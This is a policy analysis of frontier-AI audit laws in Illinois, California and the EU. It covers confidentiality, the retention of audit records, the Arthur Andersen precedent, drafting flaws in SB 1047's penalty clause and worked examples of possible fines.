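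Legislators removed the general confidentiality rule for auditors before the bill became law. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company but doesn't require anyone to publish it. For most auditors, confidentiality will depend on their contracts. Licensed accountants who rely on the law's special provisions for their profession must also follow the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' conduct code, which includes a rule on client confidentiality. The state's Government Operations Agency may adopt further standards of professional conduct, so it could restore a general confidentiality rule by regulation.

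It is unclear whether removing the rule increased openness. The old text restricted auditors, but it also expressly allowed them to answer a regulator's questions. A contract might not include that permission. A company can't use a contract to defeat a subpoena, but it may be able to use one to discourage an auditor from answering a regulator's informal call.

The public will be able to read some of the registry's information about auditors, including the procedure each one follows, with reasonable redactions for trade secrets. AB 1405 also requires the audit report to describe its limitations, such as matters the auditor didn't assess and gaps in the evidence or access. This would help readers of an Illinois report, but the California rule probably won't apply to an audit done only under Illinois law, because AB 1405 appears to cover only audits of controls needed to comply with California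 law.

### What Europe's code asks companies to publish

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. In that chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, a broader category than trade secrets.

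The code requires even less for technical documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must publish contact details that regulators and business customers can use to request the documentation, but the code only recommends publishing it. European readers therefore get the company's own shortened account of its safety work, while Illinois readers should get at least some text written by an outsider.

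### Does publication discipline developers?

The usual argument for publication is that companies behave better when others can see what they do. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analyzed an early version of the bill, argued that mandatory audits make AI systems easier to compare and discourage companies from competing by skimping on safety. Customers could avoid a developer with a bad report, and investors could ask its managers about it.

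I'd expect customers to be the weakest part of this mechanism.

A business that buys an AI model has little commercial reason to care whether the developer properly tested the model's ability to help someone make biological weapons, because catastrophic harm would fall mostly on people outside the business. It may care more about cybersecurity findings, which affect its own data. Investors have more reason to care, because a serious deviation could lead to lawsuits or stricter regulation, but redactions in the public version may hide how serious it was.

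Researchers and journalists are more likely to make use of a report, because they can compare it with the developer's published framework and the previous year's report, and notice when an auditor repeats a recommendation. The developer's employees can read it too, and some will know whether the summary is honest. Publication also exposes the auditors to criticism, which is useful while their profession has no settled standards. The committee quoted a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which urged auditors in this position to "show their work so that they too are subject to evaluation".

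The main objection to publication is that it encourages vagueness. An auditor who hopes to be hired again knows that blunt criticism will appear on the client's website, and may write "substantially complied" instead. Publication also gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague. Keeping reports secret would reduce this pressure, but fewer people would be able to notice when a report contained little. Minimum content rules seem better than secrecy. Illinois already requires the auditor to describe the methodology, and it could require the public summary to list every material deviation in the auditor's own words.

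Companies raise real security concerns about the audit process as well as about publication. MLex (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calling for federal standards on assessors' security and their access to highly sensitive information. But publishing a weakness is usually less dangerous once the developer has fixed it. Software companies often fix security flaws first and publish the details later, and Illinois could follow this practice by requiring developers to restore redacted passages once the reason for redacting them no longer applies.

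## What must be kept, by whom and for how long

Section 10 of the Illinois law requires the developer to keep two kinds of records. It must keep a complete copy of each audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", and it must keep whatever it redacts from a published document for five years. The law doesn't expressly require anyone to keep the evidence behind an audit's conclusions.

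The table compares these duties with those in other laws. The last two rows come from American financial auditing. Rule 2-06 is an SEC regulation, and 18 U.S.C. 1520 is a federal criminal statute.

| Law | Record | Who keeps it | How long | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Complete audit report | Large frontier developer | While "a frontier model" is deployed, plus 5 years | The 5 years start when deployment ends |
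| Illinois SB 315 | Passages redacted from published documents | Any frontier developer | 5 years | Not stated |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor's working papers | Nobody named | None | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Complete audit report; safety protocol with dated revisions; test records | Developer | While "the covered model" is available, plus 5 years | The 5 years start when availability ends |
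| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Employees' internal disclosures and the responses | Developer | At least 7 years | Creation of each document |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Records of checks on customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model | Operator of the computing cluster | 7 years | Not stated |
| California AB 1405 | Audit report; documents showing the basis of the results | Registered auditor | At least 10 years | Not stated |
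| California AB 1405 | Reports of misconduct by an auditor | State agency | While the auditor is registered, plus 10 years | The 10 years start when registration ends |
| EU code of practice | Model documentation, including earlier versions | Company that signs the code | 10 years | Release of the model on the market |
| EU code of practice | Records about serious incidents | Company that signs the code | At least 5 years | Date of the document or the incident, whichever is later |
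| SEC Rule 2-06 | Working papers and related correspondence | Accounting firm | 7 years | End of the audit |
| 18 U.S.C. 1520 | Working papers | Accounting firm | 5 years | End of the fiscal period in which the firm finished the audit |

### A model withdrawn in June 2030

Suppose a developer is selling one frontier model in 2028 and receives its first audit report that autumn. It releases a second model in 2029 and withdraws the first on 30 June 2030. How long it must keep the 2028 report depends on what "a frontier model" means.

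| What happens to the second model | If the phrase means the model on sale during the audit | If it means any of the developer's frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn on the same day | 30 June 2035 | 30 June 2035 |
| Withdrawn on 31 December 2033 | 30 June 2035 | 31 December 2038 |
| Stays on sale, or a newer model always replaces it | 30 June 2035 | No end date |

On the second reading, the five-year period never starts for a company that always has a frontier model on sale, so the company must keep every audit report indefinitely. SB 1047 avoided this problem by referring to "the covered model", which made sense because the bill's duties applied to particular models. The Illinois audit instead examines a company's compliance as a whole, and a single report may deal with several models.

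The second reading fits the wording better. A developer that preferred the first would have to explain which models a company-wide report belongs to, and the Act gives no method for deciding. Following the second reading only means storing one more document each year, so a cautious developer will keep everything.

Neither reading works well for a developer that uses its most powerful models only internally. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and it excludes access given mainly for research or evaluation. A company could therefore be large enough to need an audit without having deployed any frontier model, and it is unclear whether that company would have to keep the audit report. It would still have to keep any redacted passages for five years.

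If a developer has a model on sale, that shorter duty adds little for its audit report, because it must keep the whole report anyway. The duty matters more for the frontier AI framework and the transparency reports, since the Act has no other retention rule for them. Suppose the developer published its framework on 1 January 2028 with some passages redacted. If the five years run from publication, it could delete those passages on 1 January 2033, two and a half years before the earliest it could delete the audit report. Someone reading the audit report in 2034 might find that the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, when the full text of that framework may have been deleted.

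The developer must publish material changes to its framework but doesn't have to keep the previous version, so even the unredacted parts of an old framework could become hard to find. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the complete safety protocol with "records and dates of any updates or revisions". An investigator needs those dates to know which version was in force when a company made a decision.

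### The evidence behind a finding

An audit finding rests on two sets of records: the company's own logs, test results and emails, and the auditor's working papers. The Illinois Act has no retention rule for either, apart from the redacted passages.

The Act also lets the developer stop the auditor from keeping its own records. To protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and require the auditor to work on its premises. These limits may hamper the audit, and a developer that uses all of them will hold the only copy of nearly everything the auditor relied on. The Act doesn't forbid the developer to delete that copy once the audit is over.

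In the invented finding about model weights, nine of 40 sampled transfers had only one approval. The evidence would be the access logs for those transfers, the auditor's list of the sample, and notes of an interview with the head of security. If the auditor had to leave all of this with the company, and the company's system deleted logs after 12 months, by late 2029 the only support for the finding would be the auditor's word. A reader of the report would learn that the auditor examined access logs, but couldn't check what was in them.

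The limits on note-taking may have resulted from late bargaining. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* (2026) reports that amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the audit requirement. Some of the amendments dealt with protecting proprietary information, but the article doesn't mention note-taking.

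The Act's requirement that the auditor follow "generally accepted auditing standards" might partly fill the gap. In American accounting, the standards known by that term require auditors to document their work. When they audit a private company's accounts, they must keep the file for at least five years after releasing the report. A court could decide that the legislature adopted this duty by using the term. But a specific permission to stop an auditor from retaining materials would probably prevail over a general reference to standards.

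SB 1047 would have required developers to record the tests they used to judge whether a model could cause critical harm, with the results, in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". This is a demanding standard because the result of a safety test can depend on the exact wording of the prompts, the software tools available to the model, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were switched on. A summary saying that the model "passed" is nearly useless to someone checking the result later. But the bill didn't require the developer to keep the model itself. If the developer had deleted the weights, an investigator could have repeated the procedure on a similar system but couldn't have confirmed the original result.

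Employees' internal warnings are often the clearest evidence that managers knew about a problem. SB 1047 would also have required companies to keep these warnings, and their own responses, for seven years. Illinois requires a similar internal channel for warnings, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, but has no retention period for what is sent through it.

A developer that fails to keep the audit report may not face a fine, because failure to retain a record is not among the finable violations listed in the Illinois penalty section. The next auditor could still report the missing document as a material deviation, because the retention duties are part of Section 10. The attorney general might also have a case if the developer had promised in its own framework to keep certain records, since breaking the framework is a listed violation.

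### California's ten-year rule for auditors

AB 1405, in the final text that CalMatters reproduces, requires a registered auditor to keep everything it gives the client under the law and "any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis of the results" for at least ten years. The bill as introduced covered only documents provided to the client, according to an April 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so an auditor could have complied by keeping a copy of its report and throwing away the evidence.

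The rule probably doesn't apply to an audit done only under Illinois law. The earlier text in AGORA covered audits required by "any state statute", which could be read to include the Illinois Act. The final text covers audits of controls needed to comply with "state law", without naming the state. But auditors must list the "California laws or regulations" under which they work, which suggests that the legislature meant only California law.

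An Illinois audit could still qualify if it examines controls that California law also requires. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their published frameworks, and most will probably use one framework for both states. An auditor who checks whether a San Francisco company followed that framework is examining controls the company needs to comply with California law, even if only Illinois ordered the audit. The argument is plausible, but an auditor could answer that the client hired it to assess compliance with a different statute. California's Government Operations Agency could settle the matter by regulation. Either way, the rule won't cover the first Illinois audits, because registration starts only in January 2029.

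If both laws applied, an auditor could obey both. Illinois allows the developer to restrict copying but doesn't require it to, whereas California requires a registered auditor to keep the basis of its results. The auditor would therefore have to refuse any conditions that prevented this, and the developer would have to relax them or find another auditor.

The EU code of practice leaves record-keeping with the company but sets a retention period that is simpler to calculate. A company that signs the code's transparency chapter keeps its model documentation, including superseded versions, until ten years after it puts the model on the market. If the model withdrawn in June 2030 had gone on sale in February 2028, the European period would end in February 2038, more than two years after the earliest Illinois date. The Illinois period ends later for a model that stays on sale for more than five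 years. However, the European documentation describes the model and does not replace an independent auditor's file.

### What Congress did after Arthur Andersen

American financial auditors have to keep their working papers largely because Arthur Andersen destroyed papers from its audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. That October, as the SEC began to ask about Enron's accounts, Andersen managers urged staff to follow the firm's document policy, which called for the disposal of many papers. Employees shredded documents and deleted files until the SEC served the firm with a subpoena in November.

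The statute prosecutors used made it a crime to corruptly persuade another person to destroy documents needed for an official proceeding, so they had to build the case around the managers' instructions. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002. The firm had almost ceased to exist by the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005. The Court held that the trial judge had wrongly let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong, or that it had a particular proceeding in mind.

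Congress had already responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which created two crimes:

- **18 U.S.C. 1519** applies to anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record with intent to impede a federal investigation or the administration of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The investigation need not have begun, because the section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter. The maximum sentence is 20 years.
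- **18 U.S.C. 1520** applies to accountants who audit companies with publicly traded securities. It requires them to keep their working papers for five years, and a knowing and willful breach carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the accountant meant to obstruct anyone.

Congress also told the SEC to write detailed rules, and in 2003 the SEC adopted Rule 2-06, which set a longer retention period of seven years. The rule covers working papers, as well as correspondence, memoranda and electronic records that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data about the audit. The firm must keep documents on significant matters even if they are inconsistent with its final conclusion. Without that requirement, an auditor could keep only the documents that supported its published opinion.

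Little of this applies to an Illinois AI audit. Rule 2-06 and Section 1520 cover audits of financial statements, so they wouldn't apply to a safety audit even if an accounting firm did it. That is a realistic possibility, since CBS News reported that Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, told colleagues that large international accounting firms were able to perform these audits. Such a firm might have to keep its papers on a listed developer's revenue for seven years but have no clear duty to keep its papers on whether the developer's model could help someone build a weapon.

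Section 1519 is broader because it covers any person and any kind of record, but it applies only to federal matters. A developer that destroyed audit evidence to frustrate an SEC inquiry into its statements to investors could violate it. It would not apply if the only investigation under way or expected was by the Illinois attorney general. Courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence once a lawsuit is foreseeable, but this does little to prevent routine deletion before anyone suspects a problem.

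### Records and the time to sue

Records should be kept for at least as long as someone can bring a case that depends on them. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties, and the Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that in a fraud case the five years run from the fraud rather than its discovery. An accounting firm's file, kept for seven years, will therefore usually still exist when the SEC's deadline to seek a penalty passes.

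SB 315 has no limitation period of its own. Illinois's general statute allows two years to sue for a statutory penalty, but the state's courts have long held that general time limits don't bind the state when it enforces a public right, unless the legislature provides otherwise. A suit over catastrophic risk would probably count as enforcing a public right, so the attorney general may have no legal deadline, in which case the practical limit would be how long the evidence survives.

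Some harms could easily come to light that late. Suppose the developer in the earlier example announces in January 2029 that it followed its framework throughout 2028, and the auditor reports the same. In 2034, investigators trace a cyberattack to a copy of the model's weights that an employee took in 2028. The attorney general suspects that the announcement was false. The developer replies that it made the statement in good faith and reasonably relied on a clean audit, which is a defence under the Act.

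The strength of that defence depends on what the developer showed the auditor. It is strong if the developer handed over complete transfer logs and the auditor missed the theft, but much weaker if managers knew of the transfer and left it out of the logs they supplied. The audit report would still exist in 2034, but it might record only that the auditor "reviewed access logs". The auditor's working papers would show which logs it received. If the developer never let the auditor keep working papers, the attorney general would have to rely on people's memories of a meeting six years earlier.

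Auditors have reasons to dislike a longer retention duty. In its July 2025 analysis of AB 1405, the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization argued that audits create a "paper trail" showing whether companies took reasonable care. It also repeated a warning from the Senate Judiciary Committee that stored documents could expose auditors to demands from people suing their clients. Auditors who expect this may write less down. But the same records protect an auditor who did careful work. Selective record-keeping is also harder to defend under a rule like the SEC's, which also covers documents that contradict the auditor's conclusions.

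Security is a more serious objection, because a file describing a developer's weaknesses is worth stealing for as long as it exists. Illinois could reduce that risk and still preserve the evidence by having the auditor's papers stay in a sealed archive on the developer's premises, which neither side could open or destroy alone. The auditor could also take away a cryptographic hash of each document it reviewed, which is a short code that changes if the document is altered. The hashes would reveal almost nothing about the contents, but an investigator could use them years later to check whether a log produced in court was the one the auditor saw.

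## The penalties in California's vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047's largest penalty was a share of the cost of training the model and could have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The attorney general could have sought it only for a violation that injured someone, led to theft or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger. A developer that never hired an auditor would have owed no fine unless that failure had one of these effects.

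Section 22606 of the California Legislature's enrolled bill, the final text that went to the governor, would have let the attorney general sue over any violation. The type of violation determined what the attorney general could recover:

| Clause | What the attorney general could recover | When |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | A civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's training cost, or 30% for a later violation | The violation causes death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or is an imminent threat to public safety |
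| (a)(2) | The penalty in the state's Labor Code | A company silences or punishes a whistleblower in a way that breaks the Labor Code |
| (a)(3) | Up to $50,000, then up to $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations | An auditor or the operator of a computing cluster breaks the rules (the wording is faulty) |
| (a)(4) | An injunction, or a court's declaration of what the law requires | Any violation |
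| (a)(5) | Damages, including punitive damages | Any violation, though someone must normally have suffered a loss |
| (a)(6) and (7) | Legal costs and other appropriate relief | Any violation |

The bill made fines conditional on harm only for breaches of the developer's main safety duties, including the audit. It also directed courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying, so a developer could not easily have escaped a penalty by training its model in a subsidiary with no money.

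### What a missed audit would have cost

The percentages in clause (a)(1) apply to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices at the time of training, and not to wages or data. In calculating the penalty, a court would have treated a developer that owned its chips as if it had rented them.

| Cost of training computation | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
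|---|---|---|
| $10 million (a costly fine-tuned version) | $1 million | $3 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

The first row is uncertain. A company could have become a "developer" by spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but the bill doesn't settle whether the company's penalty would also have counted the cost of the original training. Counting an original training cost of $100 million would have raised the maximum for a first violation from $1 million to $11 million.

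The harm condition in the penalty clause has no minimum amount, although other parts of the bill deal with "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. For a missed audit, causation would have been harder to prove than harm. Suppose a developer skipped its 2027 audit, and an employee then stole the model's weights through an account that bypassed the usual approvals. The attorney general could have sought a fine for the poor security fairly easily. To win a second fine for the missed audit, the attorney general would have had to prove that an auditor would have found the account and that the developer would have closed it in time.

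If a developer had skipped the audit and no harm had followed, the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the audit and make the developer pay the state's legal costs. Damages would have added little, since nobody had lost anything. A developer could therefore have put off the audit until a court ordered it and paid little more than legal costs.

SB 1047 expressly left other laws in force, so a developer that missed an audit might still have been fined under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. If a missed yearly audit counts as one violation, $2,500 is trivial for a company that spends $100 million on training.

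The audit would have mattered more after a disaster. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated its risks. A favourable audit report would have been useful evidence on most of these questions, and a developer without one would have had to explain why. This would have given developers a reason to hire an auditor, but mainly if they took the prospect of a disaster seriously.

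### The faulty clause on auditors

Clause (a)(3) has two drafting mistakes. The first is that it makes an auditor liable for violating "paragraph (6)" of the audit subdivision, but that paragraph covers the developer's duty to publish the report. The ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report is in paragraph (7). Someone probably inserted a paragraph without updating the reference. The Legislature's print of 22 August already had the mistake, and nobody corrected it before the final votes the following week.

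This mistake would have had little effect, because the clause also covers an auditor who "intentionally or with reckless disregard" violates any other part of the subdivision. An auditor who knowingly lies in a report does so intentionally, so the attorney general could have used that wording instead.

The mistake about the penalty amounts is more serious. The clause sets a maximum of $50,000 "for a first violation of Section 22604" and $100,000 "for any subsequent violation". Section 22604 requires operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers are, and does not concern auditing.

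Suppose an auditor knowingly certified in 2026 that a developer had followed its safety protocol when it hadn't, and did the same in 2027. What the auditor owed would have depended on how a court read the clause:

| Reading | First false report | Second false report |
|---|---|---|
| The reference to Section 22604 is a slip, and both amounts apply to auditors | Up to $50,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| The first amount is for cluster operators only, but the second is for any repeated violation | Nothing | Up to $100,000 |
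| Both amounts are for cluster operators only, and a fine needs a stated amount | Nothing | Nothing |
| Both amounts are for cluster operators only, but auditors are subject to the overall limit | Up to $10 million for both reports together, if they are related | Included in the $10 million |

A court would probably have chosen the first reading. The clause mentions auditors twice, which would be pointless if they could never owe a penalty, and Section 7 required courts to construe the bill liberally. An auditor would have argued that courts usually read penalty provisions narrowly, and that nobody should pay a fine that legislators attached to someone else's offence.

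Even on the first reading, the fine would have been small. An auditor would have needed 101 related violations to reach the $10 million limit, and $50,000 might be less than the profit from auditing a single large developer. An auditor who was careless but not reckless or dishonest would have owed no fine on any reading. Still, the auditor's fine didn't depend on harm, so an auditor who lied about a developer's compliance could have owed $50,000 in a year when a developer that refused to hire an auditor owed nothing.

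### How the harm condition got into the bill

Early versions of the bill, written by Senator Scott Wiener, treated fines and injunctions in almost the opposite way from the final one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, explains that the attorney general could seek injunctions, damages or a shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat. It mentions no such condition for the civil penalty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis from June, describes the same scheme. In the final version, legislators required harm for a fine but no longer for an injunction.

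| | Senate versions, March and April 2024 | Assembly committee's version, June 2024 | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Developers arrange audits "as appropriate" | Certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2026 |
| Main state body | New Frontier Model Division | The same division, under a new board | Board and an existing state agency; no division |
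| Officer's yearly declaration | Certification under penalty of perjury | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance |
| Basis of the 10% and 30% | Development cost, excluding labor | Development cost, excluding labor | Cost of training computation |
| Fine for a harmless breach | Yes | Yes | No |

The June version of SB 1047 would have enforced the audit requirement much more strongly than the final version. A developer without an auditor's certificate could not lawfully have used its model commercially or offered it to others. If it released the model anyway, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the development cost, even if no one had been hurt.

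The Assembly privacy committee made the audit mandatory. Wiener's bill already had a voluntary scheme in which the state would accredit auditors, and the committee kept the accreditation. The committee's analysis gives detailed reasons for most of its amendments but only describes this one. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing on 18 June, according to CalMatters' transcript, and the committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's record of the votes, *CA SB1047*. By the 22 August version of the bill, legislators had replaced the auditor's certificate with a yearly audit. This brought the first audits forward by two years, but a developer no longer needed an auditor's approval to release a model.

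The same committee moved the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, from the state's Department of Technology to its Government Operations Agency and put a five-member board above it. The division would now accredit auditors and adjust the rules on which models the bill covered, and committee members wanted those decisions to be transparent and open to public participation. Wiener removed the division from the bill in August. Anthropic had asked for this in a July letter, and Wiener's office argued that the attorney general had always been responsible for enforcement.

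That argument leaves out the help the division would have given the attorney general. Under the June version, the division would have reviewed developers' certifications every year and advised the attorney general on possible violations. The enrolled bill directed the Government Operations Agency to write audit rules but assigned no one to check developers' submissions for violations.

The April version of the bill required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. In California, perjury is punishable by up to four years in prison. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a group of trade associations, objected in June to "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability". Wiener removed the perjury provisions in August. His office said that opponents had misrepresented them, and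 that a civil penalty would be enough to deter lying to the government.

Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the bill now had "only civil penalties for false statements to authorities". This overstates the penalties in the final text. The only civil penalty that could apply to a developer's false statement of compliance depended on harm, so a company would have owed no fine if its officer signed a false statement and no harm followed. Legislators had removed the criminal penalty without adding a civil one for such cases.

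The officer would still have had to put a good deal in writing:

- the harms the model might reasonably cause, and how serious they could be;
- the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them even if staff followed it;
- how the officer had checked compliance, including the documents and tests involved and contact details for any third parties the company had relied on.

The first statement would have been due within 30 days of a model's release, and later ones every year. The June version would have required the officer to include the auditor's certificate starting in 2028. The enrolled bill dropped this requirement, so an officer could have signed the statement without mentioning a critical audit report, unless the company had relied on the auditor to check its compliance.

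In June, Wiener promised the privacy committee that he would restructure enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which passed the bill by 9 votes to 1 on 2 July. The August amendments added the condition that a breach could be fined only once harm or an imminent threat had appeared. The strongest request for this condition seems to have come from Anthropic, whose July letter asked Wiener to greatly narrow enforcement before harm occurred. But Anthropic would have kept pre-harm enforcement for companies that failed to publish or implement a safety protocol, or that lied about one. The final clause applied the condition even to those breaches. Wiener said at the time that the amendments addressed the "core concerns from industry leaders", although they did not include everything that people had asked for.

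Industry reasonably objected to the original fines, since 10% of development cost is far too much for a late report and developers had little guidance on what some of the duties meant. But legislators could have dealt with this by setting a smaller fine for procedural breaches. A fine that depends on harm comes too late to make a developer commission an audit, which is supposed to find problems before they hurt anyone.

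### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for reasons that had little to do with audits or fines. Besides criticising the lack of an "empirical trajectory analysis", he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, which he worried could hold back innovation.

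In his veto message, Newsom doesn't discuss the audit requirement or the size of the penalties. He calls for consequences that are "clear and enforceable" and agrees with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. SB 1047's penalty clause fell short of both aims, because its rule for auditors was unclear and its main fine was available only once harm had occurred or was imminent. But Newsom didn't give this as a reason for the veto, so the veto is weak evidence that he would have rejected an audit requirement in a different bill.

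### What later laws copied and dropped

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept SB 1047's enforcement by the attorney general, its whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster. The California Legislature's 2025 analysis of a draft lists all three and describes a civil penalty with the amount still blank. The final law allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company that trains a model for $1 billion, that maximum is a hundredth of SB 1047's for a first violation. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 lets the attorney general seek the penalty for a missing document or a false statement without showing that anyone was harmed. Illinois also dropped the harm condition.

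New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train. The replacement text cut these to $1 million and $3 million, which keeps SB 1047's ratio but doesn't tie the fines to a model's cost.

California's SB 53 also dropped the duty to take reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the rules for computing clusters and the officer's signed statement of compliance. Because SB 53 requires no audits, it needed no fine on auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis of AB 1405 describes a rule that audit firms may not prevent their employees from reporting to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, in wording close to SB 1047's rule for AI developers.

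## Fines in Illinois and the European Union

Under Section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's Act, a large frontier developer that skips its audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. These maximums are fixed dollar amounts that, unlike SB 1047's largest fine, don't depend on training cost or harm. The EU's maximum fines for AI developers are far larger, at 3% of worldwide turnover, but the EU doesn't require yearly audits.

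Section 25 lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the Act requires;
- breaks the ban on materially false or misleading statements;
- fails to have a third party perform the yearly audit;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The amount of the penalty is "dependent upon the severity of the violation", but the Act doesn't list any factors for judging severity. A court could reasonably consider whether the developer acted deliberately and how much it gained, though it couldn't exceed the maximum. The attorney general doesn't have to prove intent to win a penalty for a missed audit. A developer that looked for a competent auditor and couldn't find one would still be in breach, although a court would probably treat that as less severe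 than refusing to look.

### When has a developer missed an audit?

Section 10(d) requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor, while Section 25 penalises a developer that "fails to have a third party perform" the audit. A developer can retain an auditor in a day, but the audit itself may take months, and the Act has no date for finishing it. This leaves some cases unclear:

| The developer's position on 31 December 2028 | Failure to have the audit performed? | Failure to publish or transmit? |
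|---|---|---|
| It never hired an auditor | Yes | Probably not, because no report exists |
| It hired an auditor on 20 December, and work starts in March 2029 | Unclear | No |
| The auditor has finished testing, but the report is still a draft | Unclear | No |
| It received the signed report on 1 November and has published and sent nothing | No | Yes, from 2 December |

A developer that hired its auditor on 20 December would argue that Section 25 only penalises failing to have an audit performed "as required by subsection (d)", and that subsection (d) only requires it to retain an auditor each year. The attorney general would reply that the penalty clause uses the word "perform", and that subsection (d) also requires the auditor to produce a report. The attorney general has the better argument, since a yearly audit duty would mean little if a signed contract were enough to meet it. Courts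 also often infer a reasonable time limit where a statute has none, but no one can predict whether a court would consider six or eighteen months reasonable.

The gap in the publication rule is harder to close. The 30 days for publishing a report start when the developer receives it, so a developer that never receives one may never break the rule. The attorney general could argue that a company shouldn't benefit from its own failure to obtain a report. But courts tend to read penalty clauses narrowly, and Section 25 already has a separate penalty for the missing audit.

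Developers would have the most reason to use this gap when an audit is going badly. A developer that disliked a draft could end the contract before the auditor signed the report, then hire another firm. If the second firm delivered a report, the developer would arguably have met the audit requirement, and the first firm's findings might never become public. Legislators could prevent most of this by requiring the developer to publish a report for each calendar year by a set date, whether or not the auditor has delivered one.

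### What two missed audits would cost

Suppose a developer hires no auditor in 2028 or 2029 and has no earlier violations. Its maximum fine depends on how a court counts:

| Way of counting | Violations | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| One per missed audit, and the higher maximum applies only after an earlier judgment | 2 | $2 million |
| One per missed audit | 2 | $4 million |
| Each missed audit also breaks a promise in the developer's framework | 4 | $10 million |
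| Each missed audit also counts as four failures to publish or transmit | 10 | $28 million |

The $4 million figure follows the most natural reading, which gives $1 million for 2028 and $3 million for 2029. The total falls to $2 million if "subsequent violation" means one that comes after a court has penalised the developer. Courts have sometimes interpreted laws on repeat offences this way, and this reading would lower the total if the attorney general sued over both years at once.

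A developer could increase its potential fines by promising a yearly audit in its framework. Skipping the audit would then also break the framework, which Section 25 lists as a separate violation. The maximum fine for two years of skipped audits would be $10 million ($1 million plus three times $3 million).

The fines would total $28 million if the missing public summary, published report and copies for each of the two state offices counted as separate violations each year. This is the least likely result because the duty to produce all four starts only when the developer receives a report.

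Section 25 doesn't limit "first violation" to violations of the same kind, so a developer with an unrelated earlier breach might face $3 million for its first missed audit and $6 million in total for both years. A court is unlikely to count each day without an audit as a new violation. Elsewhere, the Act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, so legislators would probably have written a daily penalty into Section 25 if they had wanted one.

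### What the EU can fine

The European Commission's *Article 101*, a page with the AI Act's text as amended in July 2026, sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently:

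- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, such as the duties to evaluate models and report serious incidents;
- ignored a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested, such as reducing a risk;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

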